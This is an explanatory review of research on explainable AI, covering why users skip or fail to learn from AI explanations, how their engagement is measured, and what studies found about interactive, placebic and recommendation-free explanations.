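# Why people ignore AI explanations, and whether interaction and control help

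## What explanation tools are for and how engagement with them is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that aims to show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. An explanation tool is software that does this. The field exists because most modern AI models learn their behaviour from data, and even their developers cannot tell from a model's internal numbers why it made a decision. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 papers, dates the formal beginning of XAI to a 2017 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first known system to a military simulation of 2002.

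DARPA split the work of explaining AI into two stages, generating an explanation and presenting it to a user. Most research has focused on the first stage, but user studies repeatedly find problems at the second, where people skip explanations or read them without connecting them to what the system does.

AI systems often act as advisers. The system recommends an answer, and a person decides whether to accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) say the hope behind adding an explanation is that someone who can see how the system arrived at its recommendation should be able to spot faulty reasoning and reject the advice. Explanations can only help in this way if the person examines them.

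### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 50 or above. An applicant earns $45,000 a year, owes $11,000 and has held the same job for four years. The model gives him 33, so it recommends refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. Here it might start from the average applicant's score of 60, subtract 25 points for the debt and 10 for the income, and add 8 for the steady job, which gives 33. The officer can compare these contributions with what she knows, for example that the applicant has just paid off a car loan, so the 25-point deduction for debt is based on old data. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which divides the output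 among the inputs using a formula from game theory.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have passed with debts of $9,000. This suits the applicant better than the officer, because it tells the applicant what to change. But it leaves out other changes that might have worked just as well, such as an income of $55,000. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tool that lists several such changes can confuse people.

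A rule covers more than one case. For example, the rule might be to refuse any applicant whose debts exceed a fifth of their yearly income, unless they have held the same job for ten years. A reader can use this to predict the recommendation for the next applicant. An auditor might also notice that hardly anyone under 28 could qualify for the exemption.

All of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and a short rule that summarises a complicated model will misdescribe some cases. Bove and colleagues hold that an explanation succeeds only if the prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands and uses it properly. They recommend checking faithfulness first, since developers can do so without recruiting users. Engagement comes after that check,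 since users may not read even a perfectly faithful explanation.

### Reading, testing and changing

The bar chart for the refused applicant is a static explanation if the officer can look at it but cannot change it, query it or act on it.

The explanation becomes interactive if she can also type a different debt or income into boxes and watch the score and the bars change. Her input changes what the explanation shows but not the model itself. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) describes a working interface like this, a spreadsheet of 16 loan applicants in which users sort the features and alter values to see whether the model's decision changes.

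In a control-linked explanation, the user can change the system's behaviour by editing what is displayed. If the officer raises the debt limit in the rule from a fifth of income to a quarter, this applicant passes, because his debts come to 24% of his income. So does every later applicant in the same position. The what-if boxes only let her test hypothetical cases, whereas editing the rule changes how real applications are decided. This works only if the model uses the rule to make its decisions. If the rule is just a summary of the model, editing it does not change the decisions.

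Researchers often use "interactive" for both what-if boxes and editable rules. *X-SYS*, by Labarta and colleagues, calls an explanation interactive when a user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. It also mentions a control-oriented form, in which people repeatedly modify a model or its data to steer the outcome. The broad label becomes a problem when someone cites a study of what-if boxes as evidence for editable rules.

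### Cognitive engagement

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used the term "cognitive engagement", from the learning sciences, for what an explanation requires of its reader. It means effortful processing of information, in which a person compares the information with what they know and draws inferences from it. The officer is cognitively engaged if they see the bar for debt, remember the car loan and conclude that the data are out of date, but not if they read the bar, accept it and sign the refusal.

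"Engagement" can also refer to other things. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) distinguishes cognitive engagement from motivation (being interested beforehand), behaviour (turning up, doing the homework) and emotional reactions. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), which is about students who use generative AI, also separates behavioural, emotional and cognitive engagement. At the bank, clicking on the chart is behavioural engagement and enjoying it is emotional engagement. Trust differs from engagement because it is a belief about how reliable the system is, which the officer can hold without having examined any explanations.

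Chi and Wylie's ICAP framework sorts learners' visible behaviour into four modes, whose initials form its name. The last column applies the modes to the loan.

| Mode | What the learner does | When reading a text | With the loan explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives | Reads silently | Reads the bar chart |
| Active | Manipulates | Underlines sentences | Sorts the bars, or picks a reason from a menu |
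| Constructive | Generates something the material did not contain | Takes notes in their own words | Predicts the effect of a smaller debt before testing it |
| Interactive | Discusses, with both partners generating ideas | Asks and answers questions with a partner | Argues with a colleague about how much debt should count |

Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases with each row down the table. Someone who only receives information tends to store it in isolation. Manipulating the information brings related knowledge to mind, generating something requires new inferences, and in a real discussion each partner can build on the other's inferences.

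In ICAP, "interactive" describes a dialogue, not a type of software. Chi and Wylie count choosing an answer from a computer menu as only active, so an officer who drags a slider to watch the bars move is using an interactive explanation in the active mode. A computer can be a partner in the interactive mode, as long as it responds to the content and the learner contributes ideas. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) does not use the interactive label when it grades people's messages to chatbots. Every record was already an exchange with an assistant, so the label would mostly have reflected the format.

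Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, argue that the visible behaviour ICAP relies on is an unreliable guide to thought. A pupil who just listens may be thinking harder than one who copies from the board. The researchers also doubt ICAP's ranking of the modes of engagement. In a study of 42 engineering students that ICAP's proponents offer as strong support, the interactive and constructive modes barely differed, and in other research sixth-graders learned algebra better from direct instruction than from carefully designed self-study materials. Chi and Wylie themselves concede that a student who is only underlining may be silently explaining the text to herself. ICAP is thus more useful for describing what a design has its users do than for establishing what they were thinking.

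Dual-process theory is usually used to explain why capable people fail to engage. It holds that people mostly rely on fast, automatic thinking, which uses rules of thumb, because slow, deliberate analysis takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people therefore form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rely on that instead of weighing each explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) put more emphasis on choice, and argue that people engage when the benefit seems worth the effort.

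People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which the Need for Cognition questionnaire measures. Buçinca and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people who score high look for more information and process it more deeply, while those who score low rely more on surface cues such as the authority of the source.

### Measuring it

Nobody can observe cognitive engagement directly, so researchers infer it from other things.

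Logs record whether someone opened an explanation, what they clicked and how long they stayed, and eye trackers record where they looked. These measures are much better at showing that someone didn't engage than that they did. An officer who never opened the chart cannot have thought about it, but one who looked at it for forty seconds may have been reading it closely or thinking about something else. ICAP classes looking at the material as passive engagement, its lowest mode.

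Self-report is easy to collect and very common. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I would like to use this system frequently", and others about trust, difficulty and complexity. Such ratings show whether people will put up with a tool, but they are poor evidence of thinking. In that experiment, the people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. Confidence ratings can also mislead. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people judged heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to a model. Their mean confidence was 73%, but their mean accuracy was 51%.

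Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI recommendation, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. If the loan officer sees 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, her overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. She has also rejected 4 of the 80 right recommendations, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call underreliance, and made 84 correct decisions in all. Researchers need to consider both errors together, because a colleague who tossed a coin for every case would accept about 10 of the wrong recommendations, a lower overreliance of 50%, but make only about half of his decisions correctly.

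Accepting a wrong recommendation also doesn't prove that someone failed to think. The officer might have worked through the case and made the same mistake as the model, so it helps to know how people do on the same cases without any AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did. The measure also requires cases with a known right answer, which is one reason experimenters like quizzes and puzzles.

Forward simulation tests whether a person understands the system by asking them to predict its output. In this case, the officer predicts what the model will recommend for a new application. The officer doesn't have to judge whether the recommendation is good, so they can pass the test and still be unable to tell when the model is wrong. People can also score well without using the explanation. If the model refuses 80% of applicants, someone who answers "refuse" every time will score 80%, and anyone who has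 watched enough decisions will pick up a pattern. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that sees the model's outputs but no explanations.

The most demanding measure of engagement is learning that persists after the explanation is gone. If the officer understood why debt matters relative to income, she should judge later applications better with the tool switched off. Gajos and Mamykina chose learning as their sign of engagement partly because existing questionnaires did not suit their study. Some tracked behavior such as homework completion over long periods, and one that was better at capturing engagement in the moment was designed for classrooms where learning was the goal. They asked three questions about each fact, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. Improvement on the last question is good evidence that people processed what they saw, but a lack of improvement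 is harder to interpret, because an expert may check an explanation carefully and learn nothing new.

### Three claims about explanations

The case for control-linked explanations combines three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

People often do not engage with explanations. Researchers can tell from logs when people leave explanations unopened, but to show that people read them to no effect, they have to measure overreliance, forward simulation (how well people predict the AI's output) or learning.

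Another possible reason people ignore AI explanations is that most are static, and a chart that cannot respond gives its reader nothing to do. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of 24 people using explanations of image-recognition systems, describes most explanations in that area as static and associates them with information overload and few ways to explore. To test the claim properly, researchers have to keep the content of an explanation the same and vary only the format.

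Surveys differ on how common static explanations are. Nguyen and colleagues covered 53 publications that appeared between January 2000 and May 2022 and reported that fewer than half of the interfaces were interactive. Their listing marks 24 of the 53 as interactive, but seven of the publications designed no interface, and without them the share is 24 of 46, or just over half. Many of the interactive ones did little more than let users click through a fixed sequence. Two reviews from 2025 counted more interactive set-ups than static ones. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, counted 44 interactive and 42 static, and Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 and 47. Cappuccio and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned an interface or interaction, which probably raised their interactive count. Static explanations are still common,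 but the claim that researchers have hardly tried anything else is out of date.

The remaining claim is that linking explanations to control makes people less likely to ignore them. Its supporters can cite memory research showing that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. They can also point out that people have a reason to read carefully when their edits have consequences. But people like control for its own sake. An officer may be glad to have an editable rule and use it to get the approvals she wants without understanding the model any better. Evidence for the claim therefore has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having control.

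## Explanations that go unopened or do not help people predict the system

An explanation of a model's recommendation, such as a bar chart, can fail to help a loan officer in two ways. She may never look at it, because she is busy or already agrees with the recommendation. Or she may read the whole chart and still be unable to predict what the model will recommend for the next applicant. Researchers who measure only her final decisions cannot tell which failure occurred. The difference matters to a designer because moving the chart to the middle of her screen will probably make her look at it but won't necessarily help her predict the model's recommendations.

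### A button that most students did not press

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) studied unopened explanations in a tutoring program. The program teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, such as timetabling, where every choice has to follow a set of rules. It gives hints based on how a student has been working, such as a suggestion to try a tool they have not used yet. A "why" button under each hint leads to six pages about how the program chose it, including one on why the program predicts that the student will learn less than others.

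Earlier research on the same program had found that students with low Need for Cognition engaged less with these pages. It had also found that students with low conscientiousness learned more when the explanations were available, while highly conscientious students learned less. Bahel and colleagues recruited 39 students who scored low on both traits because they seemed likely to skip the explanations but also likely to benefit from reading them.

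Of the sixteen students who used the original program, seven opened the explanation, and only three went beyond its first page. Of the nine who did not open it, four told the researchers they saw no need for an explanation, three said they had not noticed the button, and two said they wanted to work on the problem without distraction. A bigger button would have helped the three who missed it, but probably not the other six. A static format can hardly have put off any of the nine, because they never saw the explanation.

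The remaining 23 students used a version in which the first page opened automatically next to each hint. If they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a box appeared that described the value of reading it and asked whether they still wanted to close it. The threshold was the median time students with high Need for Cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study. Three of the 23 never received a hint, so the results cover 20.

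Fourteen of these 20 students chose to view further pages, compared with three of the 16 in the control group. Eye tracking showed that students with the new version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the control group.

Most of the effect seems to have come from opening the page automatically rather than from the confirmation box. The box appeared for ten students, and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so they may have had little left to read. The three who did not dismiss it stayed for another 10 to 28 seconds.

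Students also looked at the explanations for less time as they repeated. They viewed the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it appeared, but for about 5 seconds or less after that. This may have been sensible, since parts of the explanation were the same for every hint.

The students with the new version also learned more. Between tests before and after the session, their scores rose by an average of 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the control group. But the tests covered the algorithm rather than how the program chose its hints, which was the subject of the explanations. Nobody tested whether students could predict the next hint. Those with the new version rated their own understanding of the hints more highly, but that is weaker evidence than a test would be.

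The new version also had larger hints in a different colour, because people in a pilot study had looked at the explanation before the hint. Students may have learned more just because they paid more attention to the hints. Two students in the control group spent exceptionally long on the later pages and learned very little, so reading more did not always help.

### On the screen but barely read

An explanation can go unread even when it is on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from information such as their grades, family background and debts. For each student, they made a first prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the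 15 students.

Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. In the data from 283 participants, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had planned to compare the formats and had assumed that people would read the explanations.

The researchers had also hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the people who received it, 87% did not follow it. This figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general. The instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and people have little reason to read on when the AI has just confirmed their opinion.

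When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they took about half as long (54%) over the final choice as when it disagreed. The timer covered the whole decision, so they may have spent some of the extra time rethinking the case instead of reading the explanation. Still, the pattern fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people skip an explanation when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. It also suggests that if the loan officer and the model make the same mistake, she probably won't check the reasons, because she already agrees with the recommendation.

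Skipping explanations did not make people less accurate. Their final choices were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than twenty, perhaps because they spent longer on the harder cases. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the recommendation to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as if they had accepted every recommendation.

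When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

Text explanations made people more likely to switch, and people spent the longest on them. But the text did little to help participants with no experience of AI tell good recommendations from bad ones. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants who had used AI before switched less often, 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

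These comparisons are less certain than the finding about reading time, because Spillner and colleagues decided on the analysis after seeing the data. They also tested the text and the bar chart in a later round of the study, with a different AI model from the one used for the highlights, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But the result for newcomers to AI suggests that people can spend time on an explanation, and act on it, without getting better at judging the system.

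### Empty explanations

Psychologists knew long before XAI that people sometimes respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

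In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a nutrition app. They called an explanation placebic if it was worded like a reason but contained no information. For example, the app asked for the user's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real explanation described how the app would use these details to calculate calorie needs and other values.

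Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group that saw no explanation chose it, but four people did in the group with placebic explanations, and four did in the group with real ones. Both kinds of explanation also led to similar trust ratings, which were higher than those given without an explanation.

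With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described the results but did not test them statistically. The placebic explanations also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed that claim.

A larger experiment measured separately how people felt about explanations and what they learned from them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people work out the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third of them received no explanations and a third received placebic ones, such as that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The rest received useful ones, such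 as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

In the test, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for the placebic group and 2.9 for those with no explanations. The useful explanations were clearly better than the placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the average error. Yet the placebic and useful groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

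People sometimes read explanations and learn from them, at least when an explanation contains a short reason that also applies to the next case. Eiband and colleagues recommended placebic explanations as a comparison group because, if an experiment compares a real explanation only with none, any improvement might come from the mere presence of a reason.

### Predicting what the model will do

In the pension task, the explanations taught people how to find the right answer. Predicting a model's answers is a different task, because the model has quirks and makes mistakes. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with a model that estimated the prices of Dutch houses.

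In one study, researchers randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, a feature attribution, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Both kinds described changes to a house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000. The point version gave single values (such as a living area of 95 square metres), and the interval version gave ranges (such as 90 to 100 square metres). Because intervals show how much each value can vary, the researchers expected them to give people a broader understanding of the model.

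The experiment had three parts:

| Part | What participants saw | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | House details, the model's estimate and any explanation | Estimated the true price | The interval group came closer than the group with no explanation |
| 20 houses | House details only, with feedback after each answer | Estimated the true price and the model's estimate | No significant differences between groups |
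| 30 houses | House details, with some hidden in half the cases | Chose whether to leave the estimate to the AI | The interval group chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation, but only when all the details were visible |

Feature attributions and point counterfactuals did not produce a significant improvement over no explanation in any of the three parts.

Röber and colleagues treat the first result as evidence that intervals improved people's understanding of the model. But people could see the model's estimate when they answered, so they could have come closer to the true price just by trusting the model more and moving their answers towards its estimate. Their greater willingness to leave the decision to the AI in the third part is consistent with this. The second part was the real test of forward simulation, and there the groups with explanations mimicked the AI no better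 than people who had only seen its outputs.

This does not prove that the explanations were useless for prediction. Participants earned £1.50 for 16 to 30 minutes of fairly demanding work, and we cannot tell from completion times whether they read the explanations. Some may not have looked at them, and others may have learned nothing from them. Each explanation also covered only one house, so participants had to work out for themselves how the model would treat the next one.

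Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, removed that last difficulty by using explanations that cover the whole model. Their AI sorted wines or mushrooms into two types, based on up to six measurements. One group of participants saw rules, shown as a flowchart with a cut-off at each step. Another saw weights, which are numbers used to multiply each measurement before adding up the results, and the sign of the total decides the type. A third group saw a mixture of the two.

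The 340 participants first predicted the AI's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for half of them. They learned the AI's answer after each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the explanation matched the AI's output 90% of the time. Someone who followed it perfectly would therefore score about 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

When people could see the rules, they predicted the AI correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When the rules were hidden, they scored 63.9% on both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wine, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% from memory, better than those who had learned the rules. For mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people who could see the weights scored 65.6%, worse than those who could see the rules.

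Interviews in an earlier part of the research, in which 24 students talked through their reasoning, suggest why. Students traced a path through the flowchart when they could see it, but mixed up the cut-offs when working from memory. Students who used weights often skipped the arithmetic and remembered which measurements pushed the answer in which direction, which was less precise but easier to remember.

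In the second half of the experiment, participants had to change one measurement by just enough to flip the AI's output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between explanation types. This task is harder than prediction because people have to reason backwards from the result they want, and here they also received no feedback. Some of the students interviewed had just repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

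The explanation itself may have caused some of the failures. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated participants' choices with a computer model of how they reasoned. When the simulated users moved a wine's measurement across a cut-off in the visible flowchart, the flowchart's answer changed 61% of the time but the AI's answer changed only 33% of the time. The explanation agreed with the AI on most ordinary cases but was much less faithful near the point where the output changes, so a person could read and apply the rules correctly and still fail.

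The general public would probably do worse than the people in this experiment, because the researchers excluded another 300 who failed questions on how to read the interface and explanations. The experiment also lacked a group that saw no explanations, so the 63.9% that people scored without the rules may partly reflect patterns they picked up from the feedback.

Seeing a model's rules sometimes barely helps people predict its outputs. In *Editable XAI* (2026), people who could read but not edit a model's rules correctly predicted its house-price outputs 61.6% of the time before seeing the rules and 61.9% afterwards.

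### Choosing a remedy

If people aren't opening an explanation, designers can change where and when it appears. They can put a short version next to the recommendation so nobody has to find a button, and draw attention to a longer one when the user disagrees with the AI, since the user is more likely to read it then. Bahel and colleagues suggest switching back to explanations on request once a student's attention starts to drop, because some students found the automatic ones too frequent.

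But a visible explanation may not change what people do. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shifts and gives a brief reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Nurses and shift planners generally liked the reasons, but the reasons had no significant effect on whether they accepted the suggestions or how confident they were in their decisions. Experienced planners may be able to judge a suggested shift change without help, so this result is not necessarily a failure.

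People who read an explanation but cannot predict the system need different help, and designers first have to find out what is going wrong. Someone who forgets the cut-offs in a flowchart needs to keep it in view, while someone who struggles to add up weights may do better with fewer inputs or rounder numbers. Someone who has only seen explanations of individual houses may need a general rule that links them. If the explanation does not match the system's behaviour near the point where the output changes, the developers have to fix it, because reading it more carefully will not help.

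Getting more people to read an explanation could do harm if they cannot yet judge it. For example, if a university gave the text explanations from the dropout experiment to advisers who were new to AI, it might record more engagement while overreliance also increased.

Unlike a bar chart, what-if boxes could let the loan officer practice predicting the model. But if she never opens the tool, it will help her no more than a static chart would.

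## Nutrition advice that improved decisions without teaching anything

People who follow good advice make better decisions whether or not they think about the reasons for it. Gajos and Mamykina therefore tested whether people think about an AI's explanations by measuring what participants knew once the advice was removed. In three experiments, a simulated AI helped people compare meals. Every form of help improved their decisions at the time, but only one taught them more about nutrition than they would have learned without the AI.

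### Learning as a sign of engagement

People often learn at work while trying to finish a task, for example when a colleague helps them with a difficult case. Researchers call this incidental learning. It depends on cognitive engagement, because someone who just copies the colleague's answer can finish the case but will be no better at the next one.

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one nutrition concept, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. The quiz covered eight concepts with three questions each: a pre-test, a question on which people might get help, and a post-test without help. Questions about different concepts were mixed randomly. Half the participants finished within about six minutes.

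Each experiment compared an AI design with the same two conditions without AI. With minimal feedback, people only found out whether their answer was right. With explanation feedback, they also saw a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" after answering. The researchers randomly assigned each concept to one of the three conditions, so everyone experienced all three.

Participants read that the AI, called the Meal Assistant, was right most of the time but not always, although it never made a mistake. They did not find out whether their answers were right on the questions where it helped them, because people making real decisions often don't know the right answer.

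Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as normalized change, which compares a person's gain with the largest gain they could have made. If *before* is the share of pre-test questions someone got right, and *after* is the share they got right later, the formula is:

- (after − before) ÷ (1 − before) if the share rose
- (after − before) ÷ before if the share fell
- 0 if the share stayed the same

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore gives 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% of the possible improvement. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives −0.1 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2. The change from the pre-test to the assisted question is the immediate benefit, and the change from the pre-test to the post-test is learning. People averaged fewer than three concepts per condition, so individual scores are rough and only the group averages are informative.

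### Three ways to give the same advice

In the first experiment, the Meal Assistant's recommendation and explanation appeared together with the question. In the second, people chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw the explanation before answering but never saw a recommendation.

| Experiment | Condition | Immediate benefit | Learning |
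|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| | Minimal feedback | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| | Explanation feedback | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| 2 (268 people) | Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 |
| | Minimal feedback | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| | Explanation feedback | 0.178 | 0.354 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 |
| | Minimal feedback | 0.158 | 0.138 |
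| | Explanation feedback | 0.144 | 0.320 |

People improved a little even with minimal feedback, so an AI design has to produce more improvement than that to count as teaching. A recommendation with an explanation helped people choose the right meal at the time, but its small lead in learning over minimal feedback was not statistically significant. The explanations themselves were good enough to learn from, because people learned significantly more when the same sentences appeared as feedback.

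People who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation learned no more than people who got minimal feedback. Their first answers were no better than in the conditions without AI, and they improved only by changing their answers after seeing the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to learn, since earlier research had found that deciding first reduces overreliance.

This result is surprising because someone who picked the wrong meal and then saw the Meal Assistant recommend the other one, with the sentence about avocados, had nearly the same information as someone given explanation feedback that marked their answer wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional advice, or take information more seriously when they think it comes from human experts. People may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation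 without relating the explanation to what they knew.

The idea for the third design came from research on navigation. In 2018, Dey and colleagues found that people with a map of their location navigated equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but learned more about the area without the arrows. The Meal Assistant's explanations had a similar effect. People who saw only the explanation learned significantly more than those who got minimal feedback, and about as much as those who got explanation feedback, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right.

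The researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants and found all the same significant differences. The paper reports 300 participants for this replication in its introduction and 270 in its results, but its breakdowns by gender and by recruitment source both add up to 300. The discrepancy is probably a minor error, since the effects were about as large as in the original.

Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid online workers, who might have behaved differently. The replication addresses this concern because everyone in it was a volunteer. None of the experiments directly compared an explanation alone with a recommendation and explanation, so the comparison relies on how much each design improved on minimal feedback. Learning was 0.204 higher than with minimal feedback for the explanation alone and 0.017 higher for the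 recommendation with an explanation.

### A static sentence that people needed

The explanation that taught people was a static sentence, and the researchers got people to engage with it by removing the recommendation. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore explanations mainly because they are static. When the recommendation was on the screen, people could answer without reading the explanation. Once the recommendation was removed, they had to work out which meal the explanation favoured, which Gajos and Mamykina describe as constructive engagement, a term from the ICAP framework.

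Format may still matter in some cases. The experiments did not include an interactive version, which might have taught people even more, and a sentence with one fact is much easier to use than a chart with ten bars. The explanations were also about food rather than how the Meal Assistant worked, so learning from them would not necessarily have helped people predict its answers.

An experiment with interactive tools also suggests that the recommendation matters more. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI. Another could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but saw no recommendation. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with explanatory information, and one with an interactive tool for exploring other interpretations. The AI was right 70% of the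 time.

All three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than the group without AI before they said a theme was present. The shift was about the same size with the interactive tool as with a recommendation alone. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as the group without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

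Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the extra time did not lead to better answers. A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, because people without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present. But the experiment suggests that recommendations can influence how people judge evidence even when they have an interactive tool.

### Arrows, stakes and who benefits

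Another difference was that the green arrows on the explanation-only screen pointed to the explanation, while those in the other AI designs pointed to the recommended meal. People may have learned more only because the arrows drew their attention to the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina reply that people also learned from explanation feedback, which had no arrows. That shows that people can learn without arrows, but the arrows may still have made a difference when the explanation came before the answer. An experiment with the same arrows in every design would settle the question.

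Participants also had no special knowledge of nutrition, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Professionals might read an explanation more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone, even if they also get a recommendation. The post-test came within minutes, so it couldn't show how long the learning lasted.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called Need for Cognition, learned more from the explanation alone. In the combined data from the third experiment and its replication, their learning score was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for people low in the trait. With explanation feedback, the two groups did not differ significantly. Removing the recommendation gives people a reason to think, but some will still make less effort than others, so a company that adopted this design might widen the gap between its employees.

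### When the AI makes mistakes

Because the Meal Assistant was always right, anyone who worked out which meal an explanation supported also got the right answer. Later experiments tested explanations from AI systems that made mistakes, and the results were less encouraging.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A model that predicted the prices was wrong about 6 of the 12 houses. Some participants saw the model's prediction and evidence showing how strongly features such as the house's age counted for or against that price. Others saw the same evidence without the prediction.

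People who saw only the evidence gave the same answer as the model less often than people who also saw its prediction, both when the model was wrong (54% compared with 74%) and when it was right (59% compared with 82%). The apparent reduction in overreliance was therefore part of a general drop in agreement with the model. People who saw only the evidence were hardly better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones, and their estimates were no more accurate.

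In a second study, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw only the evidence often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge of houses. The researchers think the evidence was hard to use because people couldn't tell which price it supported. People can connect a fact about avocados to the meal that contains avocado, but a bar showing that a house's age counts strongly in favour is of little use unless they know which price it favours. Removing the recommendation therefore helps only if people can work out an answer from the explanation.

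A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction. They agreed with the model 53% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, and their estimates were more accurate than either other group's. They were given more information as well as no recommendation, so the improvement may have come from comparing the options.

An explanation that people can use may still mislead them. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two sets of exercises for fictional characters. One character, Daniel, wanted to become more flexible and lose weight, so pilates and tai chi suited him better than running and rope skipping. When the AI was wrong, it gave a true but unhelpful explanation, for example that running would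 be as intense as the person could manage. To catch the error, a reader had to notice that this did nothing for flexibility.

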